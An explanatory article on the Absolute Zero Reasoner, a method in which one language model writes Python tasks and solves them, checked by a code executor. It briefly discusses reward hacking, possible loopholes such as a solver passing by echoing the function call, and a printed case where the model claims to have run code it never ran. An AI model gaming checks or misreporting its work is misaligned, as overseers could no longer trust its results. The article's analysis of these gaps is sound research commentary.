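# How the Absolute Zero Reasoner trains itself on problems it sets

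## What is the Absolute Zero Reasoner, and what was it built to do without?

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) is a method for training a language model to reason, using problems the model writes itself. Once training is running, people supply no problems or answers. The model writes a short Python program and poses a question about it, such as what the program returns for a given input. The same model then tries to answer. A code executor, which is ordinary software, runs the program and checks whether the answer is right. Training then adjusts the model in both roles, to answer better and to write questions of a more useful difficulty, and the process repeats.

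Eleven researchers developed the method, most of them at Tsinghua University in China and the others at Pennsylvania State University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Absolute Zero*, a May 2025 preprint, and again at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In a January 2026 Wired article about the method, co-author Zilong Zheng connected it with superintelligence. "Absolute Zero" is the general idea of training without outside problems, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) is the one system the group built on that idea, with Python as its subject matter.

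### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is finished. Because of this randomness, the same question can produce a correct answer on one run, called a sampled attempt, and a wrong answer on the next.

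The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and code. A model with this training and no further training for reasoning is a base model. Base models can already solve some hard problems some of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-AI's large base model started at 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

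Reinforcement learning builds on those occasional successes. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. A reward is a number attached to a finished attempt, in the simplest case 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training changes the model's parameters (the stored numbers that determine its probabilities) so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. The starting model matters a great deal because it isn't shown any good attempts and has to produce one by chance.

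The procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the mechanics. For each question the model produces 16 attempts, and each attempt gets an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so, while other terms in the formula limit how much one update can change the model. If only 1 of the 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so training reinforces it much more strongly. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This is a persistent problem for any system that writes its own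 questions. AZR uses a related procedure.

Training also needs a way to assign the reward. One option is a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how good an attempt is. DeepSeek-AI avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large training runs, where the policy drifts towards text that scores well but isn't good. It used fixed rules instead. For a mathematics problem, the model must put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a program compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, software runs the submitted code against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, goes to attempts that keep to the required layout. Training on rewards that a program can check in this way is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and AZR is a form of it.

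### What people have to supply

The older way to teach reasoning is supervised fine-tuning. Someone supplies a question, a worked line of reasoning and the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce exactly that text. This works, but the worked reasoning is expensive to produce. DeepSeek-AI also argues that a model copying human solutions can do no better than those solutions and never explores "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways".

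So DeepSeek-AI skipped this stage and applied RLVR straight to the base model, an approach researchers now call the "zero" setting. The AIME score of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The approach is practical for developers because, as *General-Reasoner* (2025) explains, they only need to collect questions with checkable answers, without writing out the reasoning.

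The "zero" in "zero setting" means only that a model trains without worked solutions, which still leaves many training questions to collect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, which DeepSeek-AI gives as 1.6 passes through its data, so the set must have held roughly 208,000 questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes their sources as unknown. The smaller zero-setting models that Zhao and colleagues use for comparison needed between 2,000 and 484,000 examples.

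Absolute Zero removes the questions and the answers too.

| Setting | Question | Worked reasoning | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | people supply it | people supply it | people supply it |
| RLVR in the zero setting | people supply it | none | people supply it |
| Absolute Zero | the model writes it | none | the code executor computes it |

Supervised fine-tuning takes a question q, worked reasoning c and a reference answer a from a data set D. It raises log π(c, a | q), the log-probability that the model's policy π gives to the supplied text. RLVR takes only q and a from D, samples the model's own answer y, and raises the average of a reward r(y, a). Absolute Zero uses no data set. The policy produces q, the executor supplies a, and training raises two rewards together, one for the quality of the question and one for the correctness of the answer.

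Genius, EMPO and TTRL, three methods from the same months, don't use answers from people but still need their questions. This limits their tasks to those people have written down, which is the restriction that Zhao and colleagues most wanted to lift.

The "zero" in the name covers only what comes after pretraining, since AZR starts from a base model that has already learned from a great deal of human text and code. The conference abstract of *Absolute Zero* is more exact than the name, and describes doing without "any external human or distillation data". Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Levine (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, has since come much closer to training with literally zero data. Two models start from random parameters. One writes programs for a universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer), and the other learns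 to predict the bytes that those programs print. Neither trains on any natural data, yet the second model's predictions on several natural datasets improved predictably as the computation spent on self-play grew. Levine offers this as a first proof of concept. AZR is less radical but more immediately useful, since it takes a model that can already write Python and tries to make it reason better.

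### Why do without human problems?

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for doing without problems written by people. First, good ones are scarce, and they doubt that the supply can keep up as training grows. Developers already have a similar worry about running short of human text for pretraining. Second, if an AI system came to surpass human intelligence, it might learn little from problems set by people, and it would need a source of problems that grows with its own ability.

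The scarcity argument is more about the future than about the situation in 2025. Some of the zero-setting models in the group's own comparison used only a few thousand problems, which is a feasible number to collect. Zhao and colleagues also cite a result by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which training on a single human example almost matched training on thousands. So a shortage of problems was probably not what limited models of this size. It could still limit much longer training runs, or training in fields that lack a large set of checkable questions. *General-Reasoner* notes that existing work in the zero setting had mostly kept to mathematics.

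The argument about superhuman systems is harder to assess because the AZR experiments do not test it. They used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, small even at the time. One of the main base models, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 6.7% on the 2024 AIME before training, so it still had plenty to learn from human problems. The experiments can test a more modest claim that the larger argument depends on, which is that a model can improve at all by training on problems it sets itself. The group reports that it can, and that the trained model outperformed, on average, zero-setting models trained on tens of thousands of human examples.

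### Earlier systems that set their own tasks

The idea of a learner that invents its own exercises is much older than language models. Zhao and colleagues trace it to a system that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on from 1997 to 2002, citing a 2003 book chapter. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes how the system worked. Two modules, the "left brain" and the "right brain", propose experiments to each other in the form of small programs. Each can bet on how an experiment will turn out, and the other can decline the bet or accept it by predicting the opposite. The program is then run to see which prediction was right, and the loser gives up some reward to the winner. Each module therefore gains by finding experiments whose outcome it can predict and the other cannot. AZR closely resembles this system and also judges answers by running programs.

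POWERPLAY itself has a stricter design. It searches for a new task together with a modification of the current problem solver, and accepts the pair only after demonstrating that

- the old solver cannot do the new task,
- the modified solver can, and
- the modified solver can still do every task accepted before.

The search is biased toward whatever is quickest to find and validate, so the tasks start out trivial and stop being admissible once the solver's existing skills cover them. AZR has no counterpart to the third condition, so it can make an update that helps with current problems without first checking whether the update damages an older skill. Schmidhuber also left open the question of under what conditions practice on self-made tasks helps a system solve outside tasks faster. That question applies to all such systems, including AZR.

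DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and reached superhuman strength. Its opponent improved as fast as it did, so it could keep learning from the games, and the rules determined who won. But the task in Go never changes, so AlphaZero only had to find better moves and never had to decide what was worth practising.

That decision is the centre of asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, introduced and then published at a conference in 2018. One agent has two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice moves about in an environment such as a small maze, flipping switches and opening doors, and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. Because Alice sets the task by carrying it out, a repeat task is always possible,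 and an undo task is too as long as actions in the environment are reversible. The rewards are

R_B = −γ t_B  and  R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the times that Alice and Bob take and γ is a scaling constant. Bob gains by being fast, and Alice gains when Bob is slower than Alice was. If Bob fails, the rules set t_B to whatever remained of the episode, t_max − t_A, which makes Alice's reward γ(t_max − 2t_A), or zero if that is negative. With a limit of 30 steps, a task that defeats Bob is worth 20γ to Alice if it took 5 steps to set and only 10γ if it took 10. So Alice does best with the simplest task that Bob cannot yet manage, and as Bob improves, that task gets harder.

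Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried replacing Alice with random movement, in a corridor of 25 positions. Random tasks helped Bob at the start but then held him back, because random movement seldom goes far, so Bob was never set a long journey. When Alice was trained, the tasks kept getting longer, and Bob learned about as well as with a standard bonus for exploring new places. This is early evidence that the task-setter needs training too, though moving along a corridor is very different from programming in Python.

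Alice and Bob have separate parameters, whereas in AZR a single model plays both parts, so whatever it learns as a solver also changes it as a proposer. Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have invented self-set tasks, and they could not easily have claimed to be the first to combine them with mechanical checking, because Minimo, a system by Poesia and colleagues (2024), had already trained one agent to conjecture theorems and another to prove them in formal mathematics. They claim only to be the first to use self-play to get a language model to produce long written reasoning, and the first to build the whole space of problems from Python programs, their inputs and their outputs. Programs give the model a far wider range of problems than a maze or a board game would, because they can express almost any computation, and a computer can still check the answer by running them.

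## What tasks can the model set, and how does running code check them?

AZR builds every task from a triplet (p, i, o), where p is a program, i is an input, and o is the output that the program returns on that input:

o = p(i)

Each task hides one member of the triplet, which the model must recover. A deduction task hides the output, an abduction task hides the input, and an induction task hides the program. The names come from logic, where abduction means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it.

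Take a short program that adds up the squares of the odd numbers in a list:

```python
def f(xs):
    return sum(x * x for x in xs if x % 2 != 0)
```

The expression `x % 2` is the remainder on dividing x by 2, so the program keeps only the numbers that leave one. On [1, 2, 3] it skips the 2 and returns 1 + 9 = 10, which gives the triplet (f, [1, 2, 3], 10). The work divides up differently in each type of task:

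| Task | Proposer writes | Executor adds | Solver sees | Answer is correct if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | a program and an input | the output | the program and the input | it equals the output |
| Abduction | a program and an input | the output | the program and the output | the program turns it into that output |
| Induction | ten inputs and a message, for an existing program | ten outputs | five input-output pairs and the message | it returns the right output for all ten inputs |

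### Deduction and abduction

For a deduction task on this program, the proposer writes f and the input [1, 2, 3], and the executor runs f on that input and records the output, 10. The solver sees only the program and the input and can't run anything, so it has to trace the code in writing. *Absolute Zero* gives a harder example, in which the program finds the length of the longest stretch of a list that contains at most k different values. For the list [1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1] and k = 2, the trained model went through the list position by position, kept a count of the values in the current stretch, and correctly answered 4.

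The answer key is whatever Python returns when the executor runs the code, which avoids mistakes that a person writing the key by hand could easily make. For instance, dividing −3 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1 in Python but −1 in C, so a version of f that tested for `x % 2 == 1` would count −3 as odd in Python and skip it in C.

The executor marks the solver's answer by comparing values rather than text, so it accepts harmless differences, such as 10.0 for 10 or the members of a set in another order. In Zhao and colleagues' printed checking template, the proposed function is already defined when Python evaluates the solver's answer. If the released code works the same way, a solver could answer `f([1, 2, 3])` instead of 10 and pass without working out the result. This is only a possible loophole, since the sample deduction answers in the paper are all plain values.

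An abduction task starts from the same kind of proposal, and the executor again adds the output. The solver sees f and 10 and has to find a list that produces 10. The proposer used [1, 2, 3], but [1, −3] and a list of ten 1s are also correct. Even numbers add nothing to the total, so adding any number of 8s to these lists gives more correct answers. A checker that compared the solver's list with the proposer's would reject nearly all of them, so the executor instead runs the program on the solver's list and checks that the output is 10. In the paper's terms, the program p need not be bijective, meaning that inputs and outputs need not pair off one to one.

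Like Alice's repeat tasks in asymmetric self-play, every abduction task is sure to have an answer, the input that the proposer supplied, but the solver may find a different one. In one task that AZR set itself, the program searched a list's running totals for two that differed by a target amount. The solver tried several inputs, traced each one, and settled on the list [2, −1, 1] with a target of 1. This differed from the proposer's input but counted as correct because it gave the right output.

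Abduction can go beyond undoing arithmetic to any problem whose solution a program can check. The check becomes a function that returns True for a solution and False otherwise, and the solver has to find an input that gives True. Zhao and colleagues wrote such a function by hand for a logic puzzle about two people, one of whom knows the sum of two numbers and the other their product. Their 14-billion-parameter coder model gave the right pair, 4 and 13. But its written reasoning only restates the conditions and then gives the pair "after detailed analysis or by running the code", though the model had done neither. The puzzle is well known, so the model may have remembered the answer.

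The proposer gets almost the same prompt for abduction and deduction tasks. It must write a new Python function named f, with at least one parameter, that takes several steps of reasoning to follow, and supply exactly one input. The prompt describes the result as part of an "I.Q. test" for a "test subject", and suggests ingredients such as recursion, trees and dynamic programming. One line seems to be swapped between the published prompts, since the abduction prompt calls for a program whose output is hard to predict, and the deduction prompt calls for one whose input is hard to recover. This probably matters little, because the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, not on how the prompt describes difficulty.

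### Induction

An induction task reuses a program from an earlier deduction or abduction task. The proposer reads the program and writes ten inputs for it, plus a short message to the solver. The executor runs the program on each input to get the ten outputs. The solver then sees the message and the first five pairs, and has to write a program of its own. For f, the pairs might be these:

| Pairs the solver sees | Hidden pairs |
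|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] → 10 | [−3] → 9 |
| [2, 4] → 0 | [7, 8] → 49 |
| [5] → 25 | [3, 3] → 18 |
| [] → 0 | [0, 9] → 81 |
| [1, 1, 1] → 3 | [−1, −5, 6] → 26 |

The hidden pairs prevent the solver from passing by memorising the visible ones. A program made of five if-statements, one for each visible pair, would reproduce the left column but fail on the right. The executor runs the solver's program on all ten inputs and fails it if any output is wrong. The program's code can differ from f's as long as its outputs match.

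Even a real attempt to infer the program can go wrong, because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of pairs. "Add up the squares of the positive odd numbers" matches everything in the left column but fails on [−3]. Zhao and colleagues added the message to narrow the possibilities, and one that mentioned negative numbers would settle this case.

How much is left to work out then depends heavily on what the message gives away. In one printed example, the program replaced each number from 0 to 4 with another number and added up the results. The message said almost nothing, only inviting the solver to find the rule. The first five inputs were [0], [1, 2, 3], [4, 1], [2, 1, 0] and [3, 0, 2, 4], with outputs 2, 4, 7, 6 and 7. Suppose the solver guesses the general form of the rule, and write r₀ for whatever replaces 0, r₁ for whatever replaces 1, and so on. The pairs then become five equations:

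r₀ = 2
r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 4
r₄ + r₁ = 7
r₂ + r₁ + r₀ = 6
r₃ + r₀ + r₂ + r₄ = 7

The first and fourth pairs give r₁ + r₂ = 4, so the second gives r₃ = 0. The other two then leave only r₁ = 3, r₂ = 1 and r₄ = 4, which matches the table in the original program. The five pairs were just enough to infer the table.

In another printed example, the message gave the solver instructions to sort the list, multiply the element at index i by (n − i), where n is the length of the list, and add up the results. The solver had nothing to infer and only had to turn an English description into Python. Both examples count as induction tasks. The prompt forbids putting the program itself in the message, but validation doesn't check the message's contents.

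The correctness check is also weaker here than in the other two task types. Ten matching outputs do not prove that two programs always agree, and the proposer chooses the ten inputs. If none of the inputs contained a negative odd number, the "positive odd numbers" program would pass. The proposer is prompted to choose inputs that cover the whole range of the program's behaviour, but the executor cannot measure whether they do.

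Zhao and colleagues also tried a fourth task type, in which the proposer wrote a program that fails and the solver had to predict which error Python would raise. They dropped it because it needed extra computation and they saw no noticeable change in performance on outside tests.

### What a proposal has to pass

All these comparisons need a reliable output, so a proposal becomes a task only if it passes three checks. The system stores proposals that pass so later steps can use them.

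The program must first run on the given input without an error and return something. For example, f would fail on the input [1, "two"] because Python can't take the remainder of a word. A proposed induction task is rejected if any of its ten inputs fails. The model is also prompted to write programs that finish within 10 seconds.

The executor then rejects programs that use certain modules, which are ready-made pieces of Python code. The published list has fifteen entries:

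- `random`, `time`, `datetime`, `calendar`
- `hashlib`, `bcrypt`
- `multiprocessing`, `threading`, `subprocess`, `pebble`
- `os.sys`, `os.path`, `os.environ`, `sys.exit`
- `logging`

Zhao and colleagues present this as a safety measure to stop proposed programs from damaging the environment they run in. Several entries also help keep results repeatable, since anything that depends on `random` or `time` can change from one run to the next. The list is weak protection, however. It omits `shutil`, a module that can delete whole folders, although the paper's text includes it among the restricted packages. It also covers parts of `os` but not `os` itself, which can delete files too. The group recommends a separate service such as E2B for safer execution.

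The filter may be too strict in another way. The prompts tell the proposer not to use the listed words "in any form, even in comments". If the filter searches the raw text, as this wording suggests, the word "time" in a comment like "take the items one at a time" would disqualify a harmless program.

The last check is for determinism. Zhao and colleagues call a program deterministic if it always returns the same output for the same input. If f added 0 or 1 at random to its total, then 10 and 11 would both be reasonable answers to the deduction task, but a checker that had recorded 10 would reject 11. To mark tasks with random programs fairly, the checker would have to work out which outputs are possible, and perhaps how likely each one is. The group left random programs out to keep the checker simple, though it considers them promising for later versions.

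The training system could not have marked one of the paper's own demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues wrote a function that takes a completed Sudoku board, blanks out 51 of the 81 squares at random and returns the result. They gave the 14-billion-parameter coder model a board with blanks and asked for the input, which amounts to solving the Sudoku, and it answered correctly. The training filter would have rejected the program for importing `random`. Even without the filter, the abduction check would have failed the right answer, because running the function again would blank out a new random set of 51 squares, out of more than 10²² possible sets, and the two outputs would almost certainly differ.

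No computer can test every input an unlimited number of times, so the executor runs each program twice on the proposed input and requires the two outputs to match. Suppose a program returns its possible outputs with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. If the two runs are independent, the chance that it slips through is

q₁² + q₂² + …

A program that returns one of two outputs on the toss of a coin passes half the time. One that departs from its usual output in only 1% of runs passes with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%. So the double run is a weak test for rare randomness, and much of the protection against randomness comes from the ban on `random`. The double run also tests only the proposed input, although the definition covers all inputs.

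### Two runs in one process

The definition of determinism refers to independent runs, but the published template for the check calls the function twice within a single Python process. The difference matters for programs that go through a set of strings, because the order depends partly on a number, called a hash, that Python computes for each string. Real Python, a tutorial site, explains that these hashes stay the same within one session but vary between sessions. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Python sets a random seed each time it starts because predictable hashes had left web software open to attacks that overloaded it with strings whose hashes collided.

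Numbers are not affected. In a discussion on the Python bug tracker (2017), the developer Christian Heimes pointed out that Python randomises only the hashes of strings and of raw bytes, so f is safe. But consider a common way to find the most frequent character in a string:

```python
def g(s):
    return max(set(s), key=s.count)
```

On "aabb", a and b tie, and `max` returns whichever the set yields first. Two calls in one process return the same letter, so g passes the check. A new process with a different seed may return the other letter. *nondet*, a testing tool on PyPI, Python's public package index, runs functions in fresh processes for this reason. Its documentation says that calling a function twice in one interpreter is the test "anybody writes first", and that it misses Python's most common source of nondeterminism.

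No one has reported that programs like g got into AZR's training; this is an inference. If they did, the effect would depend on the task type. In a deduction task, the answer key would hold one of the two letters, and the solver could only guess which. It would be right about half the time, as it might be on a problem of medium difficulty, so the training loop could treat an unpredictable answer as a useful challenge. In an abduction task, the executor might run g under a new seed, and even the proposer's own input might no longer produce the recorded output. In an induction task, the original program could fail its own tests.

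The problem might never have arisen. verl, the training framework that AZR builds on, can now fix the hash seed before Python starts, though *Absolute Zero* does not mention doing this. The seed would also stay constant if all the processes that run the programs were copies of one parent process, because a copy inherits its parent's seed. Either arrangement would keep the answer key consistent within a training run, even if it changed between runs. The problem affects only programs whose result depends on the order of strings in a set or on the hashes themselves, and these are probably a small share.

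Using two fresh processes would close this gap but miss programs that keep state between calls. For example, a program might increase a counter outside the function on each call and add it to the result. Two calls in one process give different outputs, so the published check catches it. In two fresh processes, the counter starts from zero each time, so the outputs match and the program passes. A thorough check would compare outputs both within one process and across two fresh ones.

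The template can also reject deterministic programs. Python's "not a number" value never equals itself, so a function that returns it always fails the comparison. So does a function that returns an object of a custom class, unless the class defines equality, because Python otherwise treats two separately created objects as different. The prompts allow custom classes, so this could well have happened. Such a rejection wastes one of the proposer's attempts but doesn't add a wrong answer to the answer key.

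### Correct answers and useful problems

Apart from these gaps, execution gives each deduction or abduction task a correct answer key, even if the proposer reasoned wrongly about its own program. It doesn't show that the solver reasoned well, because the executor checks only the final answer. In the induction example about sorting and multiplying, the solver wrote a correct program and then tested it by hand with the wrong multipliers. It concluded that the outputs in the question were wrong, and "corrected" 17 to 13 and 5 to 0. The executor runs only the program, so these errors did not affect the check.

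A printed example from the version of AZR built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, is worse. The program checked whether a word begins with "code", and the input was "cookie". The model invented a string, "codecandide", that appears nowhere in the program, concluded that the comparison had succeeded, and then answered False, which is correct. Zhao and colleagues offer this as a sign of better state-tracking, the ability to follow how a program's variables change. It reads more like a lucky guess, since the program can return only True or False and a random answer would be right half the time.

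Execution also doesn't show that a problem was worth setting. A function that returns its input unchanged passes all three checks. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried to make tasks harder by having the proposer build new programs out of old ones. Given an old program g, the model often wrote one that just returned g(x), so the task was valid but no harder than before. A program can also reveal its answer in a comment or a variable and remain valid.

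Sometimes a valid program doesn't do what the proposer described. One printed abduction proposal is described as "deep algorithmic reasoning" about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list, but the code fills a four-by-four matrix using only the list's length, never its items. Any list of twenty items returns the same sixteen numbers. The solver still has to work back from those numbers to the length of twenty, but that is a much smaller puzzle than the one described.

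Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero* describes an outside three-person project in which valid proposals received no reward. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a much narrower family of functions from modular arithmetic. For most of the run, the proposer's reward was low because badly formatted proposals received a negative score. Around step 180 the model learned the format, and the reward rose to zero. A valid task scores zero when the solver gets it right every time or never, so by the reward's measure these proposals were useless for training. The result is hard to interpret because the solver often failed to format its own answers correctly. Some of the proposals may have been good questions that it could not answer in the required form.

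## What happens in one training step?

In one training step, the model proposes 64 tasks of each type, answers 64 tasks of each type, and then gets a single update based on how it did in both roles. Zhao and colleagues set the number of steps at 500. Before the first step, the base model fills the task buffers, which store valid tasks for later use. Put into words, their Algorithm 1 is:

```
fill the deduction, abduction and induction buffers with seed tasks

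repeat for 500 steps:
    repeat 64 times:
        draw a stored program and propose an induction task for it
        draw 6 stored deduction tasks and propose a new one
        draw 6 stored abduction tasks and propose a new one
        store every proposal that passes validation
    for each task type:
        collect 64 tasks and answer each of them
    compute the rewards for proposing and for solving
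    update the model
```

The parameters change only on the last line, so within a step exactly the same model writes the tasks and answers them.

### Filling the buffers

The proposer's prompt includes examples of past tasks, and at the very start there aren't any. AZR gets round this with one ready-made triplet, built on the identity function:

```python
def f(x):
    return x
```

This is the only triplet that people supply. The base model sees it as an example and writes its own program and input, which the executor turns into a new triplet. Later prompts include up to six triplets from the growing seed set, so the model soon works from its own programs. Seeding stops at 256 valid triplets, which is the batch size of 64 times a fixed factor of 4. The deduction and abduction buffers start with these 256 triplets. To fill the induction buffer, the model writes induction tasks for programs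 from the set until it has 256 valid ones. This stage does not update the model.

Zhao and colleagues say that the base model could have started without the identity function, and that they included it to show that developers can seed the loop with existing programs. The first claim is plausible because a model that already writes Python can learn very little from a function that returns its input. The prompt around the function, which people also wrote, gives far more guidance about what a task should look like.

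The system strips comments and global variables (those defined outside the function) from the seed programs, but it leaves later proposals as the model wrote them. Performance fell when the researchers stripped these too, perhaps because comments can hold hints needed to solve some tasks.

### Proposing new tasks

Each step produces 192 proposals, 64 for each task type. For an induction task, the system draws a program at random from the combined deduction and abduction buffers. For a deduction or abduction task, it draws six past triplets from the buffer for that type, puts them in the prompt, and asks the model to propose a task that differs from them.

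Changing the examples in the prompt is an easy way to vary the proposals. With a fixed prompt, all 64 deduction proposals in a step would differ only through random sampling. Even the 256 seed triplets allow more than 300 billion different sets of six, so in practice every prompt is new. A version of AZR without the examples scored lower. The sampling settings also help keep the proposals varied, because they leave out the common adjustments that favour the most likely tokens.

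Only an instruction in the prompt directs the model to write something different from the examples. None of the three validation checks measures novelty, so the system would accept an old program with one constant changed as a valid task and store it like any other.

A valid proposal also goes into its buffer whether or not it earned a reward. If the solver gets a task right every time, the proposer earns nothing for it, but later prompts may still show it as an example and the solver may meet it again. The buffers therefore collect some tasks that were no use when the model wrote them. Some of these may become useful later, because the reward depends on what the solver could do at that step. A task that the solver failed in all eight attempts at step 20 might be a good exercise at step 300, and a filter based on the original reward would have removed it. There is less reason to keep the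 tasks that were too easy, because a model that keeps improving will only find them easier.

The buffers grow quickly. If every proposal were valid, the deduction buffer would gain 64 triplets per step, and after *t* steps the share of seed triplets in it would be

256 / (256 + 64*t*)

This is one half after 4 steps, about 4% after 100, and under 1% after 500. The settings in *Absolute Zero* include a maximum of 16,384 programs, which a single buffer growing at this rate would reach after 252 steps. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how the system applies the limit.

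### Answering them

In the solve phase, the model answers 64 tasks of each type. The system uses all the valid tasks from the current step and, if there are fewer than 64, draws the rest at random from the buffer. Suppose 50 of the 64 deduction proposals pass validation. The solver then gets those 50 and 14 older deduction tasks, and it writes a new answer to each. The 14 failed proposals stay in the update with a penalty, so the model learns to avoid writing proposals like them.

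Zhao and colleagues fill the batch this way to keep training stable. If many proposals failed and nothing replaced them, the solver would train on only a few problems and its updates would become erratic.

The replacements can also hide a proposer that isn't working. In the small reproduction that Wingard describes, the solver likewise fell back on ready-made problems whenever a proposal had the wrong format. The proposer kept making format errors until about step 180, so until then much of the solver's practice must have been on ready-made problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over the 200 epochs, and the ready-made problems may account for much of that gain. When the proposer learned the format, accuracy dropped. Wingard suspects that learning to format proposals interfered with formatting or solving the test problems. Another possible cause is that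 the solver began practicing on the proposer's problems instead of the ready-made ones at about the same time.

*Absolute Zero* does not report the share of old tasks in each batch, which would show how much AZR trains on fresh problems.

### Two experiments with the buffers

Zhao and colleagues tried starting the buffers with seeds from a data set based on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, instead of seeds written by the base model. They changed nothing else, and the model still added its own programs. Its scores on coding benchmarks were higher early on, but after more training they levelled off at about the same point as with the model's own seeds. Its mathematics scores were lower.

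The coding result fits the arithmetic above. Seeds make up a small share of the buffer after a hundred steps, so a head start from better seeds should fade. The mathematics result is more surprising. The group suggests that on-policy data, which the model produces itself during training, may be a better starting point for mathematical reasoning. Alternatively, the LeetCode programs may have pulled the first proposals towards conventional coding exercises, and later proposals may have copied that style from earlier ones long after the seeds had become rare. The group gives no figures for this experiment, so the gap in mathematics could be small enough to be chance. Still, problems written by people brought no lasting advantage here, which is mildly encouraging for a method that tries to do without them.

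The final system samples examples for the proposer uniformly, so a triplet from step 5 is as likely to appear in a prompt as one from step 400. The researchers also tried favouring recent triplets, but "observed potential collapse". They don't describe what collapsed or how far it went, and they chose uniform sampling for its simplicity.

Imitation is a likely mechanism, since language models tend to follow the examples in a prompt even when told to write something new. If the examples all come from the last few steps, each round of proposals resembles the one before, and a quirk that spreads through one round will dominate the next. Uniform sampling slows this down. At step 400, the average stored triplet is about 200 steps old if proposals pass at a steady rate, so examples with a new quirk are mixed with everything the model wrote before the quirk appeared. A quirk that lasts for hundreds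 of steps will still eventually appear in most of the buffer.

### How much of the work goes into measuring difficulty

The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed. To estimate it, the model attempts each valid task eight times. With 192 proposals per step, this comes to as many as

192 × 8 = 1,536

attempts, though the number is lower when some proposals fail validation.

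These attempts are probably separate from the answers that train the solver, though Algorithm 1 does not make this clear. The settings in *Absolute Zero* list eight samples for estimating accuracy but only one training response per prompt. The code also suggests that the two are separate. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, hjkim00, uploaded a copy of AZR's main training script as part of a later project. The script sets the number of responses in an update to the batch size times the number of task types, doubled if the proposer is being trained. For AZR, this is 64 × 3 × 2 = 384, which is too few to include another 1,536 responses. A comment above the line reads "generator one batch, solver one batch". The software could split a larger set into several updates of 384, so the line is not conclusive on its own, but it agrees with the published batch size of 64 × 6.

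On this reading, the model gives each new task eight trial answers, which only measure its difficulty, and a ninth, which counts for training. A full step then looks like this:

| Responses in one step | Number | Part of the update? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 192 | yes |
| Trial answers that measure difficulty | up to 1,536 | no |
| Answers in the solve phase | 192 | yes |
| Total | up to 1,920 | 384 |

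For every answer that trains the solver, the model may write ten responses: the proposal, eight trial answers to measure its difficulty, and the answer itself. Measuring difficulty therefore takes up to 80% of the model's responses. An ordinary RLVR system with a fixed set of problems needs neither the proposal nor the trials. The extra computation replaces the time people would spend writing problems. Over 500 steps, the model writes as many as 960,000 responses, each up to 8,096 tokens long.

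The executor must also run each answer to an induction task on ten inputs, so 64 such tasks with nine answers each require 5,760 program runs per step. Most of these programs are short, however, and running them takes far less computation than generating thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Wingard reports that training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 60 hours on four A800s, which are data-centre GPUs that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *Absolute Zero* mentions clusters of A800s but not the number of hours. If the 60 hours covered all 500 steps, each step took a little over seven minutes and the whole run used 240 GPU-hours. That is within reach of a university group. Wingard's team had only about five days for the whole project, so it used a smaller model and a narrower set of problems.

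### The update

Training then uses the 384 scored responses to change the model. It turns each response's reward into an advantage, *A*, and applies that same advantage to every token in the response. The quantity that training tries to raise is the average over all responses of

(1/|*o*|) Σₜ min( *s*ₜ*A*, clip(*s*ₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A* )

Here |*o*| is the number of tokens in the response, and *s*ₜ is the new probability of token *t* divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The "clip" limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, so that there is no gain from changing a token's probability too much at once. This formula comes from PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

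The clip probably has very little effect in AZR. The training software passes over each batch only once. If all 384 responses go into one update, as the script indicates, the old and new probabilities are still equal when the software calculates that update, so every ratio is exactly 1. The update then just makes tokens from responses with a positive advantage more likely and tokens from the others less likely.

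Many RLVR methods also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This is meant to stop the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. AZR has no such penalty, so nothing in the reward pulls the model back towards its starting point. Omitting the penalty saves memory, because the training script in hjkim00's copy loads a second, unchanging model for comparison only if a penalty is switched on.

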